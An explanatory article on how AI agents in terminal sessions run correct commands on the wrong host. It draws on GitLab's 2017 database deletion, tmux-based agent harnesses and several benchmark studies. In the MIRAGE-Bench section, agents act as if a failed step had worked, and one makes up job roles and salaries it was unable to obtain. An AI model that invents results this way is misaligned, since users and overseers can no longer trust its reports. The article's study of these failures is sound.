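# AI agents in terminal sessions: how they act on the wrong host, and which checks and recovery practices help

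## What a terminal shows an agent and what it leaves out

An AI agent with terminal access is a language model connected to software that runs its text commands on a computer. Developers use these agents to edit and test code, install packages, query databases and administer servers. The work often involves more than one host, such as a laptop, a staging server for testing changes and a production server that customers depend on. A host is the machine, virtual machine or container (an isolated environment that shares the operating system of the machine beneath it) on which a command takes effect. Commands and most of their output look the same on every host, so an agent can make a sensible change on the wrong one. System administrators made the same mistake long before agents existed.

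*Terminal Agents*, a survey by Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), uses three tests to decide whether a system counts as a terminal agent. Running commands must be the main way the work gets done, the output must shape what the system does next, and taking the terminal away must change the core of the work. A tool that writes a patch in one go fails because it never reacts to a result. An agent inside a code editor or a web page can pass, even if nobody sees a terminal window. The tests apply to a task, not a whole product, so the same product may pass when it repairs a code repository and fail when it books a flight in a browser.

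### One command, from the model to the machine and back

A terminal carries text between a user and the programs on a computer. It was once a physical screen and keyboard and is now usually a window. The terminal runs a shell, such as Bash, which reads a line, identifies the command, starts it, and prints a prompt when it is ready for the next one. A session is a running shell with its own directory, user, variables and connections. A database client or any other program that takes input can be a session too.

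The agent reaches the session through a harness, the software that passes the model's commands to the computer and returns their output. Bin and colleagues give the harness other functions too, including managing how much history the model sees and enforcing rules about what may run.

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Bash tool* traces one request. A user asks for the Python files in the current directory, and the model, Claude, answers with a structured block containing the command `ls *.py`. The command doesn't run until the developer's application, which is the harness here, writes it to a Bash process that the application started earlier. Bash expands `*.py` against whatever directory that process is in and starts `ls`. The application collects the output up to a marker line that shows the command has ended, then sends the model the result, `analysis.py` and `process_data.py`.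 The model then requests another command or replies to the user.

The command returned only two file names. The model's request has fields for a command and for restarting the session, but none for a machine, a directory or a user. Anthropic's example code mixes error messages into the ordinary output and returns only that text. The model does not receive the exit code, the number a command returns when it ends (zero conventionally means success), unless the developer adds it.

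A plain pipe like this one is enough for `ls`. Text editors and password prompts are designed for a real terminal, so operating systems provide a pseudo-terminal for them. Linux man-pages' *pty(7)* describes it as a pair of virtual devices in which whatever one program writes at the controlling end reaches the program at the other end as though someone had typed it. Terminal windows use pseudo-terminals, as does tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions alive in the background. A pseudo-terminal handles an agent's typing the same way as a person's. The effect of a keystroke is not guaranteed to show immediately.

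SSH, short for Secure Shell, extends the channel to another machine over a network. *SSH Connection Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006), the internet standard for this part of SSH, defines a session as "a remote execution of a program". The user's machine opens a channel, may request a pseudo-terminal, and then asks the server to start one program, such as a single command or the user's default shell. If the request is for a single command, the server runs it and can return its exit code, which the standard recommends but does not require. If the request is for a shell, every line the user types runs on the remote machine until the shell ends, though the user is still typing in the same local window. SSH can then return only the exit code of the shell itself.

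### Three ways to give an agent a shell

In the simplest arrangement, each command runs in a new process. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way, and Anthropic's tools reference describes what carries over between commands. File changes persist because they are on disk, but environment variables (named settings that programs read, such as a database address) do not. A change of directory carries over only if the command ran in the foreground, ended with exit code zero, and finished inside the project directory or another directory the user has added. If it finished elsewhere, the harness returns to the project directory by default and appends a notice to the result. Subagents, which the main agent starts, never keep a change of directory.

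Claude Code runs each command in a fresh process but applies the aliases and functions from the user's shell start-up file, so a familiar command may do something different on that machine. The model receives output only once the command has finished or moved to the background. If the output is long, the model gets only a preview and the path of a file that holds more. Fresh processes help with remote work because a login opened in one command is gone by the next, so the agent has to name the remote machine each time.

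In a persistent session, by contrast, the agent has its own shell that stays open between commands, as in Anthropic's Bash tool. The directory and variables stay as the last command left them. This makes multi-step work easier, but it also means that a variable that selects a database at the start of a task still selects it forty commands later. Bin and colleagues make the general point that a persistent workspace carries errors forward along with progress. As with fresh processes, the agent sees only the text returned after a command runs. It cannot use editors, pagers or password prompts, because a command that waits for input blocks the session until it times out.

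In Anthropic's example code, when a command runs past the 30-second limit, the harness kills the command and the shell, starts a new shell, and returns a message that the command did not finish within 30 seconds. The message doesn't mention that the restart has reset the working directory, cleared the variables and ended any running processes. An agent that had moved into a staging directory before the timeout is now in a different directory, but its conversation history still shows it in staging. This is only sample code, and a developer can fix it by adding one sentence to the message, but it shows how easily a model's information about its session can become wrong.

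In the remaining arrangement, the agent joins a visible session that a person is also using. Warp's *Full Terminal Use*, the documentation for a terminal application with a built-in agent, describes an agent that attaches to the same pseudo-terminal as the user, sees the same screen and types into the same program. The user can work in a database client for an hour before bringing the agent in. The user can also take over, type for a while and hand control back, and the agent then resumes from whatever state the terminal is in.

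Such sharing has become more common. At first, the agent in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, could use its terminal tools only in background terminals it had created. Version 1.116 extended those tools to foreground terminals, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Updates Boost AI Agents Terminal Control and Copilot Workflow* (2026). Agents can now write to running interpreters and interactive scripts, according to GitHub (2026).

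A shared session keeps the most state, including any logins to other machines, changes of user and half-finished procedures that the person left in place before the agent arrived. The agent sees only the terminal's text, and sometimes only one screenful of it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reprints the prompt for the benchmark Terminal-Bench, under which the model may receive only the visible contents of a tmux pane. If the user logged in to another machine two hundred lines ago, the line that names it has scrolled off the screen.

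### The same screen on two machines

Suppose an agent joins a session and receives this text, invented for the purpose:

```
deploy@db1:/srv/app$ ls
backups  config  current  logs
deploy@db1:/srv/app$
```

Suppose a company has two database servers, `db1.staging.example.com` and `db1.prod.example.com`, and the prompt on each shows the user, host and directory. The common Bash prompt code `\h` prints the host name only up to the first dot, as GNU's *Controlling the Prompt* explains, so both servers appear as `db1`. (The code `\H` prints the whole name.) If the company installed both servers from one template, the directories match as well. The staging disk is full, and an agent is asked to clear old backups there. Running `rm -r backups` would be reasonable on staging but disastrous on production, and the text in the terminal doesn't show which server the agent is on.

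The user name also doesn't fully show what an account can do. If the prompt uses the standard code, Bash ends it with `#` for root, which has full privileges, and `$` for every other user. A `$` therefore shows little more than that the user isn't root. The `deploy` account may hold database passwords or be allowed to run certain commands as root, and neither appears on the screen.

Purdue University's research computing centre (RCAC) tells users in *Local, Targeting the Cluster* that an agent working over their SSH connection can do exactly what they can do. Its *On the Cluster (Login Nodes)* adds that agents' own sandboxes, which restrict what a command can touch, are often unavailable on shared machines, and that containers there do not protect users' files. The centre's configuration gives each container write access to users' real home and project directories, so an agent that correctly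 concludes it is in a container could still be wrong to assume that its deletions are harmless.

A terminal also doesn't always show which program will receive the next line. A prompt is good evidence that a shell was ready when it printed the text, but someone may have started another program since then. Some programs print nothing while they wait for input, so they look the same as busy ones. If an editor is open, text meant for a shell becomes part of a document.

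Other people's unfinished work is even harder to see. A colleague may be restoring a database from another window, but the job count that Bash can print in its prompt covers only jobs in its own shell. On Purdue's login machines, every user shares the same host, so a heavy job that one agent starts slows everyone down, even if the agent can't see that anyone else is there.

An agent can close some of these gaps by running an identity check before it changes anything. This is a harmless command, such as `hostname -f` for the full host name, whose output the agent compares with what it expects. Bin and colleagues mention one benchmark, ClawForge, in which looking at the state of the system before acting strongly separated the agents tested. The agent first has to confirm that a shell is receiving its input, because in an open editor the command would be typed into the file. Permissions and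 other people's work have no equivalent one-line test, so there the agent depends more on what its user has told it.

### Right action, wrong target

A command's target is the particular host, database, directory or account it changes. A wrong-target error is a suitable kind of action applied to the wrong target. In the example above, deleting old backups was the right action, and the only mistake would be where the agent did it. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) makes the same distinction for office software, where an agent may pick the correct email tool but write to the wrong Alex. In that case the user named the recipient, but in a terminal the error can happen when nobody has named a target.

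Many commands have an implicit target, which depends on the session's state. For example, `rm -r backups` acts in the current directory of the current host. An explicit target is written in the command or tool call itself, as in `ssh db1.staging.example.com rm -r /srv/app/backups`.

Purdue's centre offers two ways for an agent to work on the same cluster. In the first, a small server program on the user's own computer passes the agent's tool calls to the cluster. The host name is set in the program's configuration, so logging in or out within a session can't redirect those calls. In the second, the user logs in over SSH in Warp, and the agent works in whatever session is open. The permissions are the same either way, but in Warp the agent has to keep track of which host the session is on.

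People also have to keep track of the session. Microsoft's *Use the Agents window*, which covers a view in Visual Studio Code with several agent sessions side by side, advises users to confirm which session is active before they run a command, because the command runs in that session's folder. Someone asked to approve an agent's `rm -r backups` also has to know the session's state to judge it, but could check the longer command against the task without knowing that. Under Warp's "ask on first write" setting, a single approval covers everything the agent later writes to that process, so a user who lets the agent list the tables in a database client has also let it delete them.

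A command that names its target can still act on the wrong one. The agent can name the wrong server, and a short name such as `db1` may refer to different machines depending on the settings of the computer the agent runs the command from. Many commands also specify only part of the target. For example, `ssh db1.staging.example.com rm -r backups` specifies the host but not the full path, so it deletes `backups` from whichever directory the remote login starts in.

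## GitLab, 2017: an engineer deletes data on the wrong server

GitLab makes software for storing and reviewing code, and runs a public version of it at GitLab.com. On 31 January 2017 one of its engineers, Yorick Peterse, deleted most of that site's main database because he thought he was logged in to a different server. The case predates AI agents, but like many of the commands agents run, his didn't name the server it would act on. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes in detail how the mistake happened and what it took to recover.

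The site kept its data in a PostgreSQL database on two servers. The primary, `db1.cluster.gitlab.com`, handled all the work. The secondary, `db2.cluster.gitlab.com`, held a continuously updated copy so that it could take over if the primary failed.

### How the repair went wrong

At about 17:20 UTC, Peterse copied the production database to staging to get recent data for a test. Around 19:00, the load on the production database began to climb. Suspected causes included spam and a background job that was deleting a GitLab employee's account, which a troll had reported for abuse.

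By late evening the secondary had fallen so far behind that replication, the copying from primary to secondary, stopped. The primary writes its changes to log files for the secondary to read, and it had already removed some that the secondary still needed. GitLab kept no archive of those files, so the engineers had to rebuild the secondary by hand. They had to empty its data directory and then run `pg_basebackup`, which copies the whole database from the primary.

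One of the engineers emptied the directory on `db2`, as the procedure required, and started `pg_basebackup`. It hung without any useful output, even in verbose mode. After a few attempts, it failed with an error because the primary allowed too few replication connections. The engineers raised that limit on `db1` from 3 to 32, but PostgreSQL then would not restart until they also cut the maximum number of ordinary connections from 8,000, which had worked for almost a year, to 2,000. With both settings changed, `pg_basebackup` on `db2` no longer gave an error, but it still hung. An engineer ran it under `strace`, which lists a program's requests to the operating system, and learned only that it was waiting for something.

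Peterse began to suspect that the data directory on `db2` was the problem. According to the postmortem, he thought the earlier attempts might have left files in it. In its report the day after the incident, GitLab (2017) wrote that he suspected the directory itself, even though it was empty. He decided to delete it but ran the command on `db1` instead. He noticed after a second or two and stopped it, but about 300 GB had been deleted and only about 4.5 GB was left.

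### Why the host name didn't help

Peterse's prompt included the host name. GitLab's ticket proposing a fix, *Update PS1 across all hosts to more clearly differentiate between hosts*, gives the prompt as `yorickpeterse@db1:~$`. In the same format, the secondary's prompt would be `yorickpeterse@db2:~$`, which differs by one digit. The data directory had the same path on both servers, so the deletion command was also the same.

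The repair had required work on both servers, so neither prompt would have looked out of place that evening. GitLab's accounts don't explain how he ended up typing in the `db1` session, but they do mention that he had meant to stop work at around 23:00 his time and had become frustrated. He had database experience, and GitLab's *How is team-member-1 doing?* (2017), which announced his promotion, credits him with moving the company to a new major version of PostgreSQL on his own. The company's chief executive said in Increment's *the benefits of transparency* that there was no runbook to follow because the work had not yet counted as an outage.

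`pg_basebackup` printed nothing, which made it look stuck and gave the engineer a reason to delete data. It was probably working normally. Banck (2017), in *gitlab post-mortem*, explained to other PostgreSQL developers that a copy starts with a checkpoint, in which the primary writes recent changes from memory to its data files. By default, PostgreSQL spreads this work out to avoid slowing the database. Until the checkpoint finishes, `pg_basebackup` prints nothing and writes nothing on the machine where it runs. One GitLab engineer put the wait at up to ten minutes.

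In the *gitlab post-mortem* thread, Tomas Vondra, another PostgreSQL developer, doubted that a better message would prevent mistakes like GitLab's. He argued that seeing a program wait is a long way from deciding to remove the data directory, and that leftover files would have produced an error, not a wait. Robert Haas replied that GitLab had made several serious errors, but that the message was still worth adding for the next confused user. Vondra is right that the lack of a message didn't suggest a problem with the directory. But the engineers had to guess what was happening, and after the failed connections and the refused restart, they had little reason to assume that all was well.

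The developers added the message to verbose mode within weeks. It shows what the program is waiting for, but not whether the wait will end. In a later bug report, *BUG #16440*, Kolovson quoted the new line about waiting for a checkpoint and still described the program as hanging indefinitely.

Peterse could also have caught the error without looking at the host name. He expected the directory to be nearly or completely empty, and listing its contents or checking its size would have shown a full database. If he believed it was empty, he could have used `rmdir`, which removes only empty directories and would have failed harmlessly on `db1`. An agent can use the same checks whenever it has a definite expectation about what it will delete.

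### What GitLab had to restore from

Peterse reported the mistake to his colleagues himself, several minutes before the monitoring raised an alarm. They then went looking for a backup.

| Copy of the database | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Daily export to Amazon's S3 storage | The storage was empty |
| Disk snapshots by the cloud provider, Azure | GitLab had never turned them on for the database servers |
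| The secondary, `db2` | The engineers had emptied it earlier that evening |
| Daily snapshot for staging | Usable, but almost 24 hours old |
| Peterse's own snapshot for staging | Usable, and about six hours old |

The daily export failed because of a version mismatch. The export program, `pg_dump`, has to match the database's major version, and GitLab's software package chose the version by looking for a PostgreSQL data directory. The export ran on an application server, which had no such directory, so the package fell back to version 9.2. The database ran 9.6, so `pg_dump` stopped with an error every time.

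The scheduler sent an email about each failed backup, but the receiving mail server rejected these messages because GitLab had not set up DMARC, a system for verifying who sent an email, for them. Staff therefore received no email whether a backup failed or succeeded. A test restore would have exposed the problem, but nobody at GitLab was responsible for running one. The company had left Azure's disk snapshots off because it assumed that its other backups were enough.

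That left Peterse's snapshot, which he had taken for an unrelated test. Without it, GitLab would have lost almost a day of data. The engineers copied the database back from staging, which took around 18 hours because staging's cheap disks were limited to about 60 megabits per second. The staging copy also lacked webhooks, the settings that make GitLab notify other systems of events, because GitLab removes them to stop test servers from sending real notifications. The engineers had to recover the webhooks from the original snapshot in a separate step. The site was fully back at around 18:00 UTC on 1 February.

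GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes to the database. It estimated the loss at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code was safe because GitLab stored it elsewhere. The company later used it to recreate the lost projects, but without their issues or merge requests.

The restoration also risked changing the wrong server. The engineers were copying data from the staging server, `db1.staging.gitlab.com`, to `db1.cluster.gitlab.com`. GitLab's prompts shortened both names to `db1` and used the same colours in both environments. A copy in the wrong direction could have overwritten the best surviving data. The first recovery step in GitLab's log was to back up the staging data, which protected against this.

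### Clearer prompt lines

In its ticket, GitLab proposed bold red prompts for production and yellow ones for staging, showing either the full host name or a shorter form such as `db1.cluster`. Other companies took up the idea, including TrackJS, which turned its own production prompts red after reading about the incident (*learning from gitlab making production obvious*).

These changes would have helped engineers tell apart the two servers called `db1`, but they would have done much less to prevent Peterse's mistake. Both `db1` and `db2` were production servers, so both prompts would have been red, and `db1.cluster` and `db2.cluster` still differ by only one digit. A prompt that included the server's role, "primary" or "secondary", would have shown the difference that mattered. It would have to look up the role each time, because the two servers can swap roles, which would make a fixed label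 wrong.

A prompt line is also only as reliable as its configuration. IBM's *Change the shell prompt (PS1) instead of changing the hostname* explains how administrators can make a prompt display a host name other than the machine's real one, to tell similar servers apart. The prompt's format normally comes from a settings file on the remote machine, according to How-To Geek's *How do you make the Bash Prompt change colors*. A company therefore has to install its red prompt on every production server, and anyone who relies on the colour may mistake a production server without it for a safe one.

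A model that reads the shell prompt as text gets less information from it than a person does. Terminals receive colour as control codes mixed in with the text. A harness may strip these codes out, and if it leaves them in, the model gets a short string of symbols where a person sees bright red. The prompt therefore needs to include the environment in words, such as `PRODUCTION`. The model also needs information about what the server's name means. Peterse knew that `db1` was the primary but didn't notice he was on it. An agent could read `db1` correctly and still lack the information that this is the server to leave alone.

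Many agents never receive a prompt line, because Bash prints one only in interactive shells and a harness that starts a new process for each command normally uses a non-interactive one. The prompt can help an agent that shares a live session with a person, if the line is recent. Other agents need an identity check instead, which has the advantage that they can run it immediately before the change.

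### Recovery or restriction

GitLab's postmortem argues for making mistakes easy to undo rather than preventing engineers from running certain commands. It gives the example of replacing `rm` with a safer version, which might stop someone from accidentally deleting an important directory but wouldn't help with a corrupted disk or other causes of data loss. A good backup would help in all these cases. During the incident, the engineers considered blocking `rm -rf` on the PostgreSQL data directory but questioned whether that would be feasible, or necessary with proper backups, according to the copy of their live notes in *Database Incident* (zph, 2017).

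The incident is another argument against the ban. Deleting the data directory caused the disaster on `db1`, but the same command was a required step in repairing `db2`. A rule based only on the command would have blocked that repair too, and the engineers would have needed a way around it. A useful rule would also have to depend on the host.

But recovery depends on working backups, and GitLab had believed that it had them. It has since made testing routine, and its current disaster recovery policy describes a daily automated test that restores the database to a new server and runs queries on the result. Restore tests can themselves target the wrong system. The University of Cambridge's *GitLab Data Loss Incident Report* describes such an error in the university's own GitLab installation. Engineers were developing a restore procedure when a programming error changed its default target from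 "test" to "production". They attributed the first warning signs to an unrelated spike in load.

Even a good backup can't restore what users did after it was made, and it doesn't prevent an outage. GitLab had another wrong-target error on 30 November 2022, when an engineer ran a routine task meant for a local development environment. The tool's context switched to production, and the task removed Consul, a service that the production databases depended on. The whole site went down, and GitLab's *Incident review for 2022-11-30* (2022) reports about 13 million failed requests. Staff found the cause within minutes and reinstalled Consul. The outage lasted 33 minutes, according to GitLab's *2022-11-30* (2022), a far better recovery than in 2017.

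After that outage, GitLab looked at giving its engineers read-only access to production by default, and it now restricts access more than it did in 2017. Under GitLab's *Getting Access to Teleport*, staff must request access to production, and each grant expires after 12 hours. This applies least privilege to the environment but doesn't limit which commands staff can run there. It should make accidents like the one in 2022 less likely, because someone doing local development would have no reason to have permission to change production. It would probably not have stopped Peterse, who needed to change a production database server to do the repair. Unless his grant had covered only `db2`, he could still have deleted the data on `db1`.

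Google goes further and keeps people from changing production by hand. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes a policy under which changes go through automation, software that checks them first, or an emergency route that leaves an audit trail. GitLab's own analysis lists the lack of automation among the causes of the deletion, since the engineers had to rebuild the secondary by hand and without proper documentation. A script could have required the name of the server to rebuild and refused to run on the primary. In slides hosted by USENIX, Google's engineers estimated that their policy could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages they considered. They judged the policy worthwhile, though most outages would still need other measures, including recovery.

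## An agent typing into a live terminal pane

Yorick Peterse deleted GitLab's data by typing a command into a live session on the wrong server. An AI agent can also type into live sessions, for example through tmux, which divides its windows into panes, each with its own pseudo-terminal. The agent's harness can type into a pane and copy its text, even while a person is using it. This lets the agent use editors, debuggers and remote logins that a tool for running single commands can't handle. But its keystrokes go to whichever program is reading from the pane at that moment, and if that program is SSH, it forwards them to another machine.

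### From keystrokes to a captured screen

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how much effort full-screen terminal programs demand of their users. They gave the same 84 tasks in 15 programs to an AI agent and to six experienced terminal users. Their system, TUINAUT, runs each program in a container and connects it to a tmux pane outside. One turn of the agent goes like this:

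1. The harness runs tmux's `capture-pane` command, which copies the text on the screen, and adds the text to the model's context.
2. The model replies with exactly one of four actions. It can type literal text, press a key such as Enter or Ctrl+A, wait, or submit the task as finished.
3. If the action is to type or press, the harness passes the keys to tmux's `send-keys` command, which enters them in the pane. A second pseudo-terminal, inside the container, carries them to the program.
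4. The program reacts and redraws its screen by sending back text mixed with codes for colour and cursor position. Tmux applies the codes and stores the resulting screen.
5. The harness captures the new screen, and the next turn begins.

With DeepSeek's V4 Pro model reading plain text, the agent completed 209 of 252 runs (83%), while the people completed 385 of 504 first attempts (76%). Agents can therefore operate such programs about as reliably as practised users, though the agent and the people often failed at different tasks. Every run began in a fresh container with the right program already open, so neither had to work out where they were.

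A captured screen can leave out things that a person would see. *Can LLMs Test Terminal User Interfaces?* (Peng, Bissyandé and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file manager that shows which file is selected only through the styling of its row, which plain text drops. If a dialog highlights either `Yes` or `No`, an agent reading plain text may not know which one Enter would choose. TUINAUT can add colour labels to the text or send the model a picture instead.

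The same commands work without a research system. In the blog post *tmux enables AIs to operate servers safely*, the author starts a tmux session on their own machine, logs in to a server from that session and tells the agent the session's name. The agent types with `send-keys` and reads with `capture-pane`, including 15 lines from above the visible screen. This works even if the agent can't reach the server directly, for example because the server has no internet access.

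The author soon noticed that the agent was pressing Enter and running commands immediately, and replaced `send-keys` with a small function called `ts`, which removes Enter and all other control characters from the agent's text. The agent may use `ts` freely but needs approval to run `tmux` directly. Its command now appears at the prompt, where the author reads it and either presses Enter or cancels it and types a comment explaining why. The post reports one person's experience, not a test, but the arrangement has the clear advantage that the person approving the command is looking at the session where it will run.

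### The same key in different programs

The `ts` function assumes that a shell is reading from the pane, because a shell does nothing with a command until someone presses Enter. Many other programs act on single letters. The table shows what two keys do in some common programs. (A pager shows long text one screen at a time.)

| Program reading from the pane | `q` | Enter |
|---|---|---|
| Shell at its prompt | Adds a letter to the command | Runs the command |
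| The pager `less` | Closes the pager, so the next key goes to the shell | Scrolls down one line |
| The editor Vim, inserting text | Adds a letter to the document | Starts a new line |
| Vim, in its normal mode | Starts recording a macro | Moves the cursor down |
| Password request | Adds an invisible character to the password | Submits the password |
| Confirmation such as `[Y/n]` | Usually counts as "no" or as an invalid answer | Accepts the default, here "yes" |

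A command that is harmless in a shell can do damage in another program. `df -h` shows how much disk space is free. If an agent types it into a pane where Vim is open in normal mode, the `d`, the `f` and the space after them delete everything from the cursor up to and including the next space on the line. The remaining characters only move the cursor. `ts` wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because it happens without Enter.

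An agent that types a command at a password prompt submits a wrong password, and several of those may lock the account. If it types a password at a shell prompt by mistake, the password appears on the screen, in the shell's history and in the model's context. The agent's text can also join on to a half-typed command that a person has left at the shell prompt.

### A failed login and a queued deletion

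Some harnesses let a model send several lines of input in one reply, which saves time and model calls. Suppose an agent is working in a pane on an administration machine called `admin1` and has to delete old backups on a staging server. `admin1` happens to keep its own backups under the same path. The agent sends two lines at once:

```
ssh deploy@db1.staging.example.com
rm -r /srv/app/backups
```

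The shell on `admin1` reads the first line and starts `ssh`. The second line waits in the pseudo-terminal until a program reads it. If the login succeeds without a password, `ssh` picks up the waiting line and passes it to the staging server, which deletes the right backups. But suppose the staging server refuses the connection. The screen would then look roughly like this:

```
dev@admin1:~$ ssh deploy@db1.staging.example.com
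rm -r /srv/app/backups
ssh: connect to host db1.staging.example.com port 22: Connection refused
dev@admin1:~$ rm -r /srv/app/backups
dev@admin1:~$
```

When `ssh` fails, the local shell resumes reading input from the pane, where a complete command is already waiting. The shell runs it, deleting the backups on `admin1`. The command appears twice because the terminal displayed it when it arrived and the shell displayed it again when reading it. The only error message is about the login. `rm` normally prints nothing when it succeeds, so the screen ends with an ordinary prompt, and the last exit code is zero.

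Joining the lines with `&&`, which runs the second command only if the first succeeds, makes matters worse. If the login worked and the remote session later ended normally, the local shell would then delete the wrong backups, the ones on `admin1`.

The agent can prevent the mistake by sending only the `ssh` line and reading the result. If the connection is refused, it sees the error and the `admin1` prompt, and no deletion is waiting to run. If the login succeeds, it sees the new prompt, runs an identity check and only then sends the deletion. The blog author's `ts` function would also have helped because it strips out line breaks. The author would have seen both commands joined on one line, with neither started.

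Working in single steps takes more model calls, but the agent can safely group some commands, such as those that only list files. It should stop and read the output after any step meant to change the host, the user or the program in the pane, because the effect of everything it types next depends on whether that step worked.

The connection could still drop between the check and the deletion. If `ssh` has exited by then, the deletion command goes to the local shell. Including the deletion in an `ssh` command that names the host prevents this, because the local shell won't run the deletion even if the connection fails.

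### Agents that assume the switch worked

Reading the result only helps if the agent acts on it. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied agents that failed to do so in chat and web tasks. In one run in a simulated company, an agent had to message two employees, Mike Chen and Mark Johnson, about their invalid passwords. It messaged Mike, but its click to open the chat with Mark failed. The page still showed the chat with Mike, and the agent sent him the message meant for Mark.

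The researchers turned this into a repeatable test. They took recorded runs, found the points where an agent switched chats, and replaced the page that followed with the page from before the switch, so the switch appeared to have failed. They asked various models for the next action, and another model judged whether that action accounted for the failure. Across these tests and similar ones on websites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best but still acted as if the step had worked in about 21% of cases, compared with 39% for GPT-4o and 56% for two Llama models. The judge agreed with human labels only about three quarters of the time, so these figures are approximate.

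Those models are now old, and current ones may do much better. The test is still useful because it closely resembles a failed login, in which the agent asks for a switch, the switch doesn't happen, and the screen shows that it didn't. Noticing the failure wasn't always enough. One agent recognised that it couldn't reach a colleague, but then made up the job roles and salaries it had been told to ask for.

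### How a harness decides that a command has finished

To work in single steps, the harness has to detect when each step ends. A pseudo-terminal carries text but no signal that a command has ended, so harnesses rely on a pause in output, a time limit, a recognized prompt or a special marker.

Waiting for silence is the simplest method. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a setting for how long the terminal must stay unchanged before the agent gets the output, but the right length is hard to choose. *Octo::Tools::Terminal* explains that Octo, another agent, went from half a second to 3 seconds and then to 10. Long builds often pause for several seconds between stages, and each pause that outlasted the setting meant sending the whole conversation to the model again. A longer wait does no harm at a password prompt, which stays quiet until it is answered. But even 10 seconds would have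 been far too short for GitLab's silent `pg_basebackup`. A program that shows a clock or a spinning symbol causes the opposite problem, because its screen never stops changing.

A time limit guarantees that the agent gets an answer, but the command may still be running. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Linglong Agent Service*, tested this in a system that lets a central service run an agent's tools on other machines. When they ran a command that needed longer than its limit, the service returned after three seconds without reporting an error, and the command later created its file. When they broke the connection partway through a 12-second command, the command kept running and the next one had to wait for it. An agent that treats a timeout as a failure and tries again may therefore make the same change twice.

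Looking for a prompt is faster, provided the harness knows what the prompt looks like. In *Terminal tool gets stuck after exit code* (2025), users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, complained that the agent kept waiting after commands had finished. One user fixed this by replacing a decorative prompt theme with a plain prompt. A harness can also mistake output for a prompt, for example when a command prints a saved terminal log that ends in `$`.

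The harness can instead make the shell print a unique marker after each command, as Anthropic's sample code does. Ordinary output is unlikely to contain the marker, but the terminal also displays what the harness types, so a harness that doesn't distinguish the two may find the marker in its own input and stop waiting too soon. If the command opens an editor, the marker doesn't appear until the editor closes. If the harness types the marker command as a separate line, that line may end up in the document being edited. After a remote login, the marker shows that some shell ran the line, but not which host it ran on.

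An agent's terminal tool can also report success when an end-of-command marker is lost. In the forum thread *Agent terminal reports "no exit status" for most commands* (2026), a reply to a Cursor user explains that an older version of PowerShell, Microsoft's shell, doesn't reliably send these markers over remote connections to Windows machines. Cursor now reports no exit status when this happens, but previously it could report exit code zero.

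Even a correct exit code needs interpreting. Peng and colleagues ran automated tests on 197 terminal programs and recorded 1,033 apparent crashes, but only 179 were real faults in the programs. The rest included cases where a program printed its instructions because an argument was missing, and cases where it closed normally after Ctrl+C. The researchers ended up classifying crashes by the text left on the screen.

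### Waiting times and lost sessions

Zhang and Jiang also measured how long these decisions take, comparing Linglong's default method with telling the harness which prompt to expect. The default method recognised some prompts and otherwise waited until the time limit ran out.

| Task | Default method | With the expected prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Seven steps in an interpreter | 4.59 seconds | 0.57 seconds |
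| Six steps in a debugger | 2.52 seconds | 0.52 seconds |
| Four steps in a JavaScript session | 2.47 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| Entering a new host, user or interpreter | 6.07 seconds | 0.34 seconds |
| Leaving it again | 6.07 seconds | 6.07 seconds |

Once the harness recognised the prompt, an ordinary step took about 0.05 seconds, even over a connection that had needed 8.2 seconds to set up. Almost all the delay came from deciding whether a step had finished. Leaving a host stayed slow because the script had no prompt to match for the shell it was returning to. Commands also start to take effect on the previous host again at that point, so the harness has the least information about the screen when the target changes.

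Zhang and Jiang used scripts instead of a model and repeated most of these measurements only a few times. The results show what a harness does with given input but not how well an agent would cope.

Running each command in a fresh process took about 4 milliseconds, compared with 53 for a step in a persistent terminal. But without a persistent terminal, the scripts failed every trial of the tasks that depended on the state of a running program, such as a debugger or an open database session. They passed the tasks that could keep their state somewhere else, such as in a file.

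In two of the failures, no tool reported an error. In one, the agent changed directory in one call and wrote a file in the next, and the file landed in the top directory of the workspace. In the other, the agent relied on an environment variable from an earlier call and produced an empty file. An agent that changes to a staging directory and then runs `rm -r backups` in a new process would make the same mistake and could delete the wrong `backups` directory.

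The agent may not know whether it has a persistent terminal or its commands run in fresh processes. When Zhang and Jiang opened 40 new sessions on Linglong, the first ten got persistent terminals and the other thirty ran their commands in fresh processes. Neither the responses nor the service's log showed the difference. An agent that saw its directory persist in one session could reasonably expect the same in the next.

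The worst result came from a chain of nested logins. In all eight trials, the script wrote its file on the wrong host, even though the expected text appeared on the screen, the file had the right contents, and the prompt was normal. A one-line identity check didn't catch the mistake, because the wrong interpreter echoed the check back. Zhang and Jiang found the misplaced files only by checking the machines from outside the session.

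A good identity check returns something that the typed command doesn't already contain. `echo db1` is a poor check because it prints `db1` on every machine, and a program that only repeats its input would pass it too. The agent also needs to know the right answer in advance, or it may accept whatever name comes back.

### Prompt lines that software can read

Instead of guessing from the screen, a harness can have the shell report its own state. OpenHands replaces the normal prompt with a block of JSON, a structured text format. In a proposed code change, neubig (2026) lists its contents, which include the exit code of the last command, the user, the host and the directory. If the agent in the earlier example had sent its login as a separate step, the block after the refused connection would have contained something like this:

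```
{"exit_code": "255", "username": "dev",
 "hostname": "admin1", "working_dir": "/home/dev"}
```

`ssh` returns 255 when it can't connect, and the host is still `admin1`, so the harness could detect the failed login without interpreting the error message. If both lines had been queued, the deletion would have run next and produced a second block with exit code zero. The host name would still have been `admin1`, but the files would already have been gone.

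The block shares a channel with all other output. neubig describes a bug in which a program was still printing ASCII art when the prompt appeared. The two were mixed together, so the harness found no valid block and the evaluation failed. Failing was better than falling back on the previous block, which would have presented old information as current.

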